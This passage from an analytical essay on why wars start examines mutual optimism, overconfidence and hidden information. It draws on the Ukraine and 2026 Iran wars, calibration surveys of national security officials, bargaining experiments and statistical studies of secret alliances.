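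Putin's and Zelensky's public statements are not good evidence of what they privately thought. Putin had reason to sound certain of victory whatever his generals had told him. Zelensky promised resistance, which is not the same as predicting success. A Ukrainian government that gave itself only a small chance might still have fought, because it cared more about keeping the country's independence than Russia cared about ending it. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv is better evidence than Putin's speech, because a failed attack would hurt Russia far more than an empty boast. The attempt is consistent with Russia having expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

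Early in Russia's war in Ukraine, many observers asked whether Putin was rational. Debs answers that most Western analysts, given the two countries' resources, had also expected a quick Russian victory. People often blame a dictator's bad forecasts on frightened advisers, but Putin's advisers could not have misled analysts in other countries. Moscow may still have reasoned badly, since flattery and careful study can lead to the same wrong answer, but it had no obviously better forecast to adopt.

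The failure of the attack also does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. Debs lists other wars between very unequal opponents, including the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 and the American wars with Iraq. In each, the stronger side had at least three times the weaker side's capabilities, and in one case 77 times. The indexes behind these ratios cover things that are easy to count, such as population, industry and military spending, but not morale or the skill with which an army will defend a city.

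Ukraine could not have corrected Moscow's estimate of its resistance just by promising to hold out, and a more convincing demonstration of its strength might have shown Russia what to attack. Washington made Russia's plans public before the invasion, but Moscow learned nothing from this about how well the Ukrainians would fight. Even if Russia had been convinced that they would fight well, it might have prepared a larger invasion, and it is unclear whether Moscow and Kyiv could have agreed on any terms.

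### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing Iran's nuclear programme. Azizi and van Veen (2026), in *America and Israel against Iran*, write that Israel presented the prospect of a rapid victory, in which killing Iran's political and military leaders would set off protests that would bring down the government. The CIA considered this analysis "farcical", but it matched President Trump's expectation that overwhelming force, or the threat of it, would quickly make Tehran give way. Azizi and van Veen think the recent American operation against the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, probably strengthened this expectation.

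Israel may not have believed everything it told Washington, because it had an interest in persuading its ally to join the attack. Trump has since given another account of his expectations. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) reports that on 20 November he said he had at first thought oil would reach $300 a barrel, and that he would "absolutely" go to war again to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. If both statements are true, he fought from resolve as well as optimism, and a more accurate forecast of the costs might not have stopped him. But he said this after his party had lost the Senate, and he had an obvious reason to present the costs as lower than he had expected.

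American specialists had been studying a war with Iran for decades. In *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, Ewers and Tabatabai conclude that much of what happened had appeared in those studies, and that it remains unclear whether the president took them seriously. The specialists had also made mistakes. The table combines Ewers and Tabatabai's review with the expectations that Azizi and van Veen describe.

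| Expectation | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Killing Iran's leaders would bring down the government | Israel, and apparently the Trump administration | The government survived, and more radical officers took over |
| The government would survive the loss of its leaders | American specialists | It did |
| Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz only as a last resort | American specialists | Iran restricted it early, while letting its own oil through |
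| Iran would spare Gulf states that stayed out of the war | American specialists | It attacked all six on the first day |
| Iran's allied militias would join in on a large scale | American specialists | They did much less than expected |

Iran expected to outlast its enemies. It had dispersed its forces, decentralised command and planned to retaliate for every attack, according to Azizi and van Veen. It could spread the war's damage and raise energy prices in the United States by striking the Gulf states and making the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for most ships. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) calls this a strategy of attrition by a government preparing for a long confrontation.

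Khatib, in *From Illusion of Decisive Victory to War of Attrition*, thinks that Iran, too, was overly optimistic because it expected higher costs to force its enemies to retreat quickly. But the United States produces much of its own energy, and the heavier burden fell on China, India, Japan and Europe, which had little say over when the war ended. Azizi and van Veen disagree with him about the effect on Washington, and credit the closure of the strait with helping to bring about the ceasefire of 8 April. All these writers infer Iran's expectations mainly from how it fought, and none quotes a prewar Iranian document.

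A change in who advised the president, or whom he listened to, would probably have done more to prevent the war than disclosure by Tehran. The strongest evidence that a settlement was possible comes from Oman's foreign minister and Britain's national security adviser. By their accounts, the talks were approaching a compromise that was reasonable by the standard of the 2015 nuclear agreement. The American government already had much of the information it needed, and the CIA's dissent did not depend on Iran opening its missile sites.

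Iran did have something to reveal, however. After Israel bombed its consulate in Damascus in April 2024, and again after the American strikes of June 2025, it retaliated cautiously. Some observers took this for weakness, but Chatham House now argues that Iran was holding back capabilities and studying its enemies' missile defences. According to Azizi and van Veen, Iran's new leaders think the restraint was a mistake because it made the country look weak. A bigger show of force in 2025 might have discouraged the attack of 2026, but it would also have used up weapons and risked a wider war sooner. Chatham House's reading is not certain, because a country that was weak in 2025 and rebuilt its forces over the following months would have behaved in much the same way.

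Azizi and van Veen give another reason to doubt that disclosure would have been enough. They suspect that the United States and Israel wanted to eliminate Iran as a capable adversary and dominate the region. If so, no agreement about uranium would have satisfied the attackers, however well each side understood the other.

Fighting did not bring the two sides' expectations together as quickly as Wittman's account of how wars end would suggest. When they met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April, both behaved as if they had won. The United States brought fifteen demands and Iran ten. Iran appeared willing to freeze uranium enrichment for five years and dilute its highly enriched uranium at home. The United States wanted a twenty-year freeze and the uranium shipped to its own territory. On 14 April it began a naval blockade of Iranian ports.

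In late June the United States and Iran agreed to stop attacking each other and meet again, according to a US official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. By 19 July, Iranian authorities were reporting American attacks on 95 locations in ten days. The two countries reached a memorandum that expired in August without a lasting settlement, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026). In September Iran announced seven conditions for further negotiations, which it had passed to Washington through Qatar, but it has never published the full list.

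By mid-November both sides were acting as if time favoured them. Trump was counting on the blockade to force concessions, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Iran's leaders took encouragement from the Republican losses in the midterm elections and demanded that Washington move first. But each side has reason to doubt its position. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, thinks Iran cannot survive the blockade indefinitely and will eventually escalate. American commanders have warned that a deployment lasting into 2027 could reduce the military's readiness, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Al Bayan in *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران*. A US military official denied that the commanders had said time was running out.

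Trump held off from new strikes, apparently because he had come to believe that they would not change the outcome and could provoke attacks on energy facilities in the Gulf. According to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026), he told CNN on 8 November that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress. His restraint fits the view that governments fight less when they expect less from fighting, though pressure from the Gulf states and the election defeat may also have influenced him.

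The latest reports, from 20 and 21 November, show signs of both diplomacy and escalation. Trump said that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he would accept, while CBS News reported that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive. Qatari mediators were in contact with Washington and Tehran. Iran's foreign minister still hoped for a diplomatic end to the war but wanted guarantees that Washington was serious. Iran has good reason to want them, since its enemies have attacked it twice during negotiations. It also refuses to readmit nuclear inspectors while the war continues, so outsiders now know less about its programme and any agreement would be harder to verify.

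### Crises that histories of wars leave out

All four wars offer some evidence that at least one side expected too much. But like Blainey's survey, these cases leave out crises that ended peacefully. The invented figures below show why this matters. Both cases have 100 crises, ten of which become wars, and both sides are optimistic before eight of those ten wars.

| Case | Beliefs in the crisis | Wars | Peaceful crises | Risk of war |
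|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism is equally common in peaceful crises | Both sides optimistic | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| | Not both optimistic | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Optimism is rare in peaceful crises | Both sides optimistic | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| | Not both optimistic | 2 | 72 | 3% |

A historian who studies only the ten wars finds optimism in eight of them in both cases, even though optimism has no connection with the risk of war in the first case and multiplies it more than tenfold in the second. The historian can tell the two cases apart only by also studying the crises that ended peacefully. Those are harder to study, partly because governments that back down have less reason to publish their war plans, and partly because people disagree about what counts as a crisis.

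The winter of 1912 is a useful comparison because many of the conditions of 1914 were already present. The belief in the offensive that Van Evera describes was common across Europe, yet no general war followed, so that belief was not sufficient to cause one. But comparing two crises cannot isolate the effect of the British warning, because other conditions had also changed by 1914. Russia, Germany and their allies were two years further along in their military plans, and the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had given Austria a stronger grievance against Serbia.

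Private records can mislead too. Officials prepared the Japanese paper of September 1941 for a conference that would decide on war, and they may have included the hope of a change in American opinion because a plan with no path to success would have been hard to present. A minister may warn of defeat to get a larger budget, or predict victory to get a rival's job. The best evidence is a forecast from someone who had no reason to slant it, or who acted on it to his own disadvantage.

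Hindsight also affects which forecasts people call mistakes. Analysts rarely ask why a winning government was so optimistic, though its reasoning may have been as poor as a losing government's. In April 2026, Azizi and van Veen judged Iran's assumptions about the first phase of the war more accurate than those of its enemies. If the blockade later forces Iran to accept American terms, historians may call the same assumptions overconfident, although what Iran's leaders knew on 27 February will not have changed.

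## Experiments and surveys on overconfidence and hidden information

Historians can seldom establish the true odds of a war, or how much a government could have known about them. Participants in surveys and experiments aren't deciding whether to fight a real war, but researchers can ask them questions with known answers, or set the rules of a dispute and decide what each side sees. Researchers can also count the disputes that end peacefully.

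### Officials who are too sure of their answers

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has collected the largest public set of probability estimates by national security officials. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, although 59 percent were US citizens. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar organizations.

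Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the 63,130 answers concerned facts the officials could have looked up, and about 2,500 were forecasts.

A single answer cannot show whether an estimate was sound, so Friedman measured calibration, or how closely the probabilities officials gave matched how often they were right. Of the statements that officials had given a 90 percent chance of being true, 57 percent were true. When officials claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

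The table compares them with online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

| Group | Statements given 80%: share true | Statements given 95%: share true |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Online workers | 55% | 55% |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 75% | 85% |

The online workers are a fairer comparison than the tournament forecasters, because they took the same survey as one group of officials. The forecasters answered different questions, which may have been easier.

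Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. An official who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If only 57 percent of such statements are true, the average is about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can score by answering 50 percent to everything.

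The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They had relevant knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they were so certain of their answers that they lost the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 percent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

The exact size of the bias depends on the questions. If a survey contains many statements that sound true but are false, well-informed people will look more overconfident than they are in their daily work. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found the same pattern in almost every subset, but he did not draw the questions at random from the judgements that officials have to make.

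Another of Friedman's results is less open to this objection. The officials were more inclined to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points, while the error for statements they gave a 90 percent chance was 33 points. To check whether his wording had caused this, Friedman gave the two halves of an audience opposite versions of each question. For example, one half estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Over 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and the sum was above 100 percent for 244.

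By the same arithmetic, if the planners in each capital ask "what are the chances that we win?", this bias alone could produce mutual optimism, with the two estimates summing to 1.10, even if neither side had a secret or unusual confidence in its own army. An excess of 0.10 closes the bargaining range only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are below a tenth of the stake. If the costs were higher, explaining the war would require a further source of disagreement. If the planners instead asked about the enemy's chances of winning, the bias would make them too pessimistic.

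### Why overconfidence is not the same as optimism

Friedman measured whether officials were too certain, not whether they were too optimistic. By this measure, a general who is sure of defeat when the odds are even is as overconfident as one who is sure of victory.

When his officials said they were 80 percent certain, they were right 55 percent of the time. Suppose governments A and B make the same error about a war between them. If both have the same evidence, and it gives A a 55 percent chance of winning, A will put its chance at 80 percent and B will put its own at 20 percent. Both are badly overconfident that A will win. But because their estimates add up to 100 percent, they can still settle, on better terms for A than it should get.

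Suppose that two governments have different evidence, and that each government's evidence justifies putting its own chance of victory at 0.55. The two estimates add up to 1.10, and with costs of 0.1 each, a settlement exists. If both governments put their chances at 0.8, the sum is 1.60 and no settlement exists. This kind of overconfidence magnifies a disagreement that has another source. It would also magnify shared pessimism, and shared pessimism makes a settlement easier to find.

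The survey supports the theory of mutual optimism only when combined with evidence that governments' errors favour their own side. Friedman suggests that the tendency towards false positives contributes to mutual optimism, but he reports no test of whether officials overrate their own country's chances of winning a war.

### War games and imaginary crises

The political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues came closer to measuring optimism about oneself in a war-game experiment published in 2006. About 200 people played over a computer network as leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before the game, they predicted their rank among all the players, from 1 (best) to 200 (worst).

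If the players' predictions had been right on average, their mean predicted rank would have been about 100. Players who went on to make unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves 60th on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war. Players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels did not predict how well players expected to do.

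The peaceful players also thought they would beat most of the others, so confidence alone was not enough to cause an attack. Something other than optimism could explain the 15-place gap between the two averages. Johnson and his colleagues did not assign confidence at random, and people who enjoy fighting may both attack more and expect to be good at a war game. Predicting one's rank among 200 strangers is also different from estimating the odds against one particular opponent.

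Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Dead Certain* that players of a competitive game may simply have been trying to win. In a follow-up, they therefore asked 130 men at a Californian university, most of them students, what they would do as US president in three crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. In each crisis, the men could make concessions, negotiate or use force. They also rated how likely their chosen policy was to succeed, from 0 to 10.

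Participants chose negotiation in 56 percent of cases, force in 34 percent and concessions in 10 percent. Men who chose more aggressive policies were more confident that their policies would work, with a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Political ideology predicted aggression better, with a correlation of 0.31. Confidence still predicted aggression after accounting for ideology, but the relation almost disappeared among Republicans alone and among Democrats alone.

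General optimism, measured with a standard personality test, did not predict aggression. Its correlation with aggressive choices was slightly negative and close to zero. If anything mattered, it was confidence in a particular plan. This is relevant to attempts to predict war from a leader's temperament.

However, the experiment cannot show that confidence led the men to choose force. They rated only the policy they had chosen, so someone who ordered an attack and rated it 8 out of 10 might have rated negotiation 9. They may also have raised their ratings to justify their choices. Johnson and colleagues point out that, because the crises were imaginary, nobody can say which of the men were overconfident.

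### Bargaining when one side knows more

People brought their own beliefs to these games and crises. Other experimenters test whether hidden facts cause conflict by giving players true information or withholding it.

Kai Quek, who blames a commitment problem for Japan's attack in 1941, ran a laboratory experiment to compare commitment problems with private information as causes of fighting. In his game, one player demands a share of a prize, and the other accepts or fights. In a second stage, the balance of power has shifted towards the player making the demands. Some treatments held that player to its first demand, while others let it ask for more once it had become stronger. Quek also varied whether the players knew each other's costs of fighting.

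Theory predicted peace when the rules enforced the first demand and both players knew all the payoffs. Removing enforcement made conflict much more frequent, but hiding information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

Quek's first result is good evidence that commitment problems can cause conflict without any disagreement about the facts. His second is weaker evidence against private information as a cause. Where shifting power already leads many pairs to fight, fewer peaceful pairs remain for hidden information to disrupt. The risk-return trade-off also favours the safe demand under some payoffs, even when costs are hidden. Finally, the players were uncertain about the cost of fighting, which is part of resolve, while Blainey's argument is mainly about strength.

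*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) describes an experiment in which two players divide a resource. Each player is either strong or weak and knows only their own strength. If they fail to agree, they fight, and part of the resource is lost. A strong player facing a weak one takes everything that remains, and players of equal strength share it.

Suppose each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a fight reduces the resource from 1 to 0.7. A strong player gets 0.7 by fighting a weak one and 0.35 by fighting another strong one, so it expects 0.525 on average. Two strong players who meet are therefore mutually optimistic, since each expects more than half the resource and their expectations add up to 1.05. If each knew the other was strong, each would expect only 0.35 from fighting and both would prefer an equal split.

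The players in this experiment could not show their strength, only make claims about it. In one treatment they sent messages to each other. In another they sent them in confidence to a mediator with no information of its own and no power to enforce anything. In theory the mediator can still make peace more likely. With the numbers above, its best policy is as follows:

- If both players say they are weak, it proposes an even split.
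- If one says it is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.7 for the strong player and 0.3 for the weak one in five cases out of eight, and an even split in the other three.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes an even split half the time. Otherwise it walks away and they fight.

A weak player has no reason to lie, because claiming to be strong would risk a fight it might lose. A strong player offered an even split cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. It estimates a four in seven chance that the opponent is strong, which makes fighting worth exactly 0.5, so it may as well accept. Only one pair in eight ends up fighting.

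The mediator keeps the peace partly by concealing what it has learned. If it told each player how strong the other was, a strong player would never accept an even split with a weak one. But inspectors who could verify strength would do better than the mediator in this example, because every pair could find a settlement once each side's strength was proven.

In the laboratory, Casella and colleagues found that players were more honest with the mediator than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness. But they reached peace no more often than players who communicated directly, even when the mediator was a computer following a publicly announced version of the best policy. The policy is fragile because, if even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player offered half should put the chance of a strong opponent slightly below four in seven. Fighting then becomes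 slightly better than accepting. Players refused offers less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the mediator's advantage.

So more honest information did not bring more peace. This is evidence against the hope that confidential talks alone will overcome private information. The result should not count heavily against transparency, because the messages were unverified and many players still lied.

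Players do not always settle, even when they know each other's strength. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) told players how strong each of them was before they bargained. When players chose their own demands, conflict was more likely if one was much stronger than the other. When they responded to a mediator's proposed division, the balance of power did not affect the likelihood of conflict.

The first of these results need not contradict Blainey's finding that a clear preponderance of power is safer. He thought an even balance dangerous because governments find it hard to judge, and these players did not have to judge it. Herbst and colleagues attribute the conflicts to strategic uncertainty, meaning that each player was unsure what the other would demand. Equal players have an obvious reason to expect an even split, but unequal players can agree that one is stronger and still differ over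 how much more it should get. Disclosing military strength would not remove this uncertainty.

### When an offer to settle is a sign of weakness

A newer experiment closely resembles the dice game from the debate over the 2007 theorem. Baranski and Cox (2025) registered the plan, *Bargaining and Conflict with Private Information*, before they began. Two players each see their own secret number between 0 and 100, then bargain over 120 tokens. If they fail to agree, the player with the higher number gets 100 tokens and the other gets nothing, so a fight destroys 20 tokens.

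Suppose the players can split the tokens equally, with 60 each. A player with the number 55 would win 55 percent of fights against a random opponent and expects 55 tokens from fighting, so the split looks attractive. But the player's answer matters only if the opponent also accepts. If opponents accept only with numbers below 60, the player should refuse, because it would beat 55 out of 60 of them and a fight would be worth about 92 tokens.

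Every other player can follow the same reasoning. Once those with numbers near 55 refuse, the players who still accept are even weaker, so a player with 50 should refuse too. In the end nobody accepts. Baranski and Cox predict that no split will succeed unless it gives one player at least 100 tokens, since only then does that player have nothing to gain by fighting.

In the dice game, careful reasoning prevented the contest, because either player could refuse to play and an opponent's willingness to fight suggested strength. Careful reasoning leads to more conflict in this game, where either player can start a fight and a willingness to settle suggests weakness. If real people reason less carefully than the theory assumes, more of them should settle than it predicts. Governments sometimes fear that a peace offer will look like an admission of weakness, and that fear would be rational in this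 game.

Baranski and Cox planned to recruit 64 people for a pilot study. Participants would play the first rounds in silence, the next after chatting with their opponents, and the last in teams of two. Baranski and Cox expected the chat to convey nothing credible, because every player would want to seem stronger than they were. Truthful and effective chat would suggest that private information is easier to overcome than the models assume.

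### From individuals to governments

Most participants in these studies decided alone, whereas a government's forecast of a war passes through staffs, committees and intelligence agencies before it reaches the leader. Research that Friedman cites found that individual biases persist in groups. Members with different views can correct one another, though, while members who already agree tend to become more extreme.

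Finished intelligence work does not show the consistent bias found in his survey. Of the earlier studies he describes, one covered 1,514 Middle East forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Another examined 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over time. A third found both errors in 99 American forecasts.

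The officials in Friedman's survey gave quick answers to questions that had no consequences, and he describes the results as a measure of intuition. Analysts who spend weeks on a forecast and know that colleagues will check it have more reason to be careful. But leaders do not always wait for analysts or listen to them. Friedman's example is the George W. Bush administration, which assumed without much study that it could easily stabilise Iraq after overthrowing Saddam Hussein.

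Small stakes have different effects in different experiments. In the war games, players could attack out of curiosity because nobody would die, whereas most leaders would presumably be more cautious. In Casella and colleagues' experiment, players' mistakes cost them little partly because of how the game was structured. A strong player offered half was almost indifferent between accepting and fighting, and much larger sums would not have changed that. A government could be in the same position when an offer is only slightly worse than what it expects from war.

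### Why bias can outlast disclosure

Showing the other side convincing evidence removes private information, but it does not necessarily remove overconfidence, which concerns how people judge the evidence they have. The officials Friedman surveyed overestimated how well they knew NATO's defence spending, even though nobody was hiding it from them.

People who overrate what they know also see less need to learn more. In the ultimatum example, an inspector who can tell A whether B is strong saves A the combined cost of war, 0.2, whenever war would otherwise have occurred. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is strong, it values the inspector at 0.02. But among statements that Friedman's officials gave a 10 percent chance, 32 percent were true. At that rate, the inspector is worth 0.064, more than three times as much. An overconfident A may therefore reject an inspection agreement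 that would have benefited it.

If the inspection goes ahead anyway, it can correct the error when the evidence is conclusive, such as a count of missiles. But an overconfident visitor can tour an enemy's barracks and leave with the same opinion of the enemy's morale.

Friedman also tested a remedy that requires nothing from the rival. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading a short text. It showed how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read it.

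The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect, though large for two minutes' reading. It closes about two fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' average score and 0.25, the score they would have received by answering 50 percent every time. The trained officials therefore still did worse, on average, than if they had answered 50 percent to every question.

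Almost all of the improvement came from caution. Untrained officials' answers were on average 28 points away from 50 percent, and trained officials' were 23 points away. If the same training moved both sides' estimates of their chances in a war towards 0.5 in that proportion, the amount by which their sum exceeds 1 would shrink by a little under a fifth. In the first example of mutual optimism, with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6, the excess would fall from 0.30 to about 0.25. That is still more than the combined costs of 0.2, so there would be no settlement. Training with so small an effect could prevent a war only if the two sides were already close to a deal.

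Training could also backfire if only one side took it. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.28, so the excess is 0.18 and a settlement is just possible. Training B alone would make it less sure of losing and raise its estimate to about 0.32. The excess would then be about 0.22, and a settlement would no longer be possible.

A more specific correction for the bias towards false positives is Friedman's advice that analysts spread their estimates over several possible outcomes instead of judging one. Planners would then have to give probabilities for victory, defeat and stalemate that add up to 100 percent. This would stop planners from inflating their estimates because they were asked only about victory, but it would not reduce any faith they have in their own side. Unlike an inspection, this method would not give an enemy a list of targets.

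Because each official took the survey only once, Friedman could not test whether the training had a lasting effect or only made people cautious for the next half hour. He proposes repeated surveys to find out. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that the colleges have already made the training part of their core curricula.

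## Statistical studies of hidden and observed military strength

Unlike experimenters, researchers who study real disputes seldom know what information each side had, because few governments record their estimated odds of winning on the eve of a crisis. Several researchers have instead counted things that should make governments better or worse informed about each other, such as secret alliance treaties or satellites that photograph a rival's bases. Their data include the years without crises that case histories leave out. But states did not acquire these treaties and satellites at random, so those that had them may have differed from other states in ways that also affected the risk of war.

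### Why ignorance is hard to count

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if uncertainty causes war, then the outbreak of war must be partly random. A statistical model of war uses measured facts, such as the sizes of two armies, and its error term covers whatever those facts do not explain. If published figures showed that state A was stronger than state B believed, B could read them too and correct its estimate. The mistakes that remain concern things the figures do not reveal, so the figures cannot predict them, however complete the records are.

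Researchers can avoid this problem by using facts that were secret at the time and came out later. They can also measure the conditions that lead governments to misjudge each other, rather than the misjudgements themselves. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018), for example, starts from the fact that leaders in a crisis must guess how outside countries will respond. It links domestic uncertainty to inconsistent estimates of rivals' strength and resolve, and so to a greater risk of fighting.

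### Secret allies

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub asked whether states with secret alliances, which historians can date, got into more disputes.

A government with a secret ally can estimate the odds more accurately than its opponent can. Suppose A and B each have capabilities of 10, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If A has a secret ally with capabilities of 5, A knows that its chance is 15 in 25, or 0.6. B still puts its own chance at 0.5, so the two estimates add up to 1.1. If the alliance were public, B would count the ally too and put its own chance at 0.4. A public ally strengthens A just as much without causing disagreement, so public alliances are a natural comparison for secret ones.

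In Bas and Schub's calculation, each government also guesses how much secret help its opponent might have. In the last column of the table, which continues the example, each side allows for hidden help worth 2.5, half of what a secret ally would provide.

| Who has a secret ally | A's true chance | Sum of estimates if neither suspects the other | Sum if each allows for some hidden help |
|---|---|---|---|
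| Both | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Only A | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When governments suspect that their opponents have secret allies, they lower their estimates of their own chances of winning, which lowers the sum of the two estimates in every pair of states. If neither government has secret allies, both are too pessimistic, which is how the sum can fall below 1 in some pairs.

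Bas and Schub combined three standard datasets: an index of national capabilities, a collection of alliance treaties that notes which provisions were secret, and a list of militarised disputes. They controlled for the two states' relative power, the distance between them, their types of government and their existing alliances. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of a dispute from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. In another version of the test, an increase in the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the likelihood from 2.6 to 3.1 percent.

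The relation is in the direction Blainey's argument predicts and held in several versions of the model, but its size is harder to interpret. By the inequality given earlier, a sum of 0.8 always leaves room for a settlement, while a sum of 1.3 rules one out unless the two sides' combined costs of fighting are at least 0.3 of the stake. Yet an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the risk by only half a percentage point. One reason may be that most pairs of states have nothing to fight over, whatever they believe. Another is that the treaties are a rough guide to belief, since spies may have discovered some of them and some allies would not have kept their promises. The data also omit secret alliances that historians have never found, which would probably make the measured effect too small. A third possible reason is that governments drew the inference Fey and Ramsay describe and lowered their estimates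 when a rival stood firm.

Bas and Schub call two states mutually optimistic without subtracting the costs of war, so their definition is looser than the inequality. They also count disputes, most of which never become wars. Their example is the crisis that followed Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908. Serbia counted on Russian support, and the two countries had different expectations about whether Germany would get involved. The crisis ended without a war after Germany openly backed Austria and Russia gave way. It is also a weak example of a hidden treaty, because Germany and Austria had published the text of their alliance twenty years earlier, though Serbia could not know how far Germany would go.

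The main threat to the result is that states may sign secret alliances because they expect or want a fight. In April 1866, Italy secretly promised to join Prussia in a war against Austria if Prussia started one within three months. The war began in June. A dataset would record a secret alliance followed by a conflict, but Prussia had sought the alliance in order to fight. Comparing secret alliances with public ones removes only part of this problem. States in danger seek both kinds, but a state planning an attack has a special reason to keep its alliance secret. A more convincing test would follow the same alliance before and after its text became public. If secrecy caused the danger, disputes should become less likely once the rival knew about the alliance.

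### Uncertain outcomes and disagreement about them

In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016), Bas and Schub found that states were less likely to fight when the result of a war was harder to predict, which at first seems to suggest the opposite.

The two findings are compatible because uncertainty about an outcome is different from disagreement about it. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.5. It may do so because the two armies are evenly matched and both governments know it. B then also puts its chance at 0.5, so they agree even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. Or A may not know whether B is strong, which would give A a 0.2 chance, or weak, which would give it 0.8, and thinks the two equally likely. If B is in fact strong, B puts its own chance at 0.8, and the two estimates add up to 1.3 rather than 1. An inspection could end A's uncertainty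 about B's strength, but not the uncertainty that comes from the accidents of war.

In Fearon's model, the bargaining range is as wide as the combined costs of fighting, whatever the odds. An unpredictable war should therefore be no less likely than a predictable one if both sides agree about the odds and judge a gamble by its average result. If leaders are cautious, however, the odds do affect the range. Suppose a leader values a share of the stake at its square root, so that a quarter of the stake is worth half as much to him as the whole. If he has an even chance of winning everything, he will accept a quarter of the stake to avoid the gamble, and so will an equally cautious opponent. Even if fighting had no costs, the bargaining range would be half the stake. At odds of 0.9 to 0.1, the two leaders would accept no less than 0.81 and 0.01 of the stake, and the range would be only 0.18.

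Bas and Schub emphasise that war is unpredictable partly because other countries may join it. A strong state surrounded by weak ones can ignore them, but when several states are similarly strong, any of them could change the result. Bas and Schub therefore built a measure that covers all the relevant states, gives more weight to powerful ones, and is highest when many states are equally strong. They calculated it for the whole international system and for five regions.

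Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports a comparison between low and high levels of system-wide uncertainty (the 10th and 90th percentiles of observed levels). The probability of a conflict was 15.6 percent at the low level and 9.7 percent at the high level. The expected number of new conflicts per year fell from about 11 to less than 1. Within regions, the yearly number fell to about a quarter of its value at low uncertainty, but the effect on the probability of a conflict was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

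The fall from 15.6 to 9.7 percent is a reduction of a little over a third, while the fall from 11 conflicts to less than 1 is one of more than nine tenths. The yearly count is less trustworthy because it provides only one observation per year, and the global distribution of power changes slowly, along with trade, weapons and much else. The study's chief weakness as evidence about cause is that a period with many strong states may have been peaceful for some other reason.

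The result also seems to contradict Blainey's finding that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace, but both could be true if a large imbalance of power encourages the stronger state to make threats and the weaker one usually gives in. Blainey counted wars, while Bas and Schub counted militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force. A threat that succeeds without a war therefore appears only in Bas and Schub's data.

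Openness could weaken this caution, as in the earlier example of a government that learned its rival was weaker than it had feared. A separate study by Schub, *Are You Certain?*, comes closer than any treaty dataset to measuring what leaders believed. It uses declassified documents about Cold War crises involving the United States to measure how sure American leaders were about an opponent's military strength. Schub argues that certainty favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it does not. Unjustified certainty is most common when the officials who oversee diplomacy have no part in the estimates, or when leaders have never been in combat.

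This fits Friedman's survey, in which officials were more confident than their knowledge justified. But the documents cover only the American side, so they cannot show whether the two governments' estimates were incompatible. A president who has already decided to fight might also exclude the diplomats from discussions, in which case the decision would have caused the bad estimate.

### Satellites and the loss of surprise

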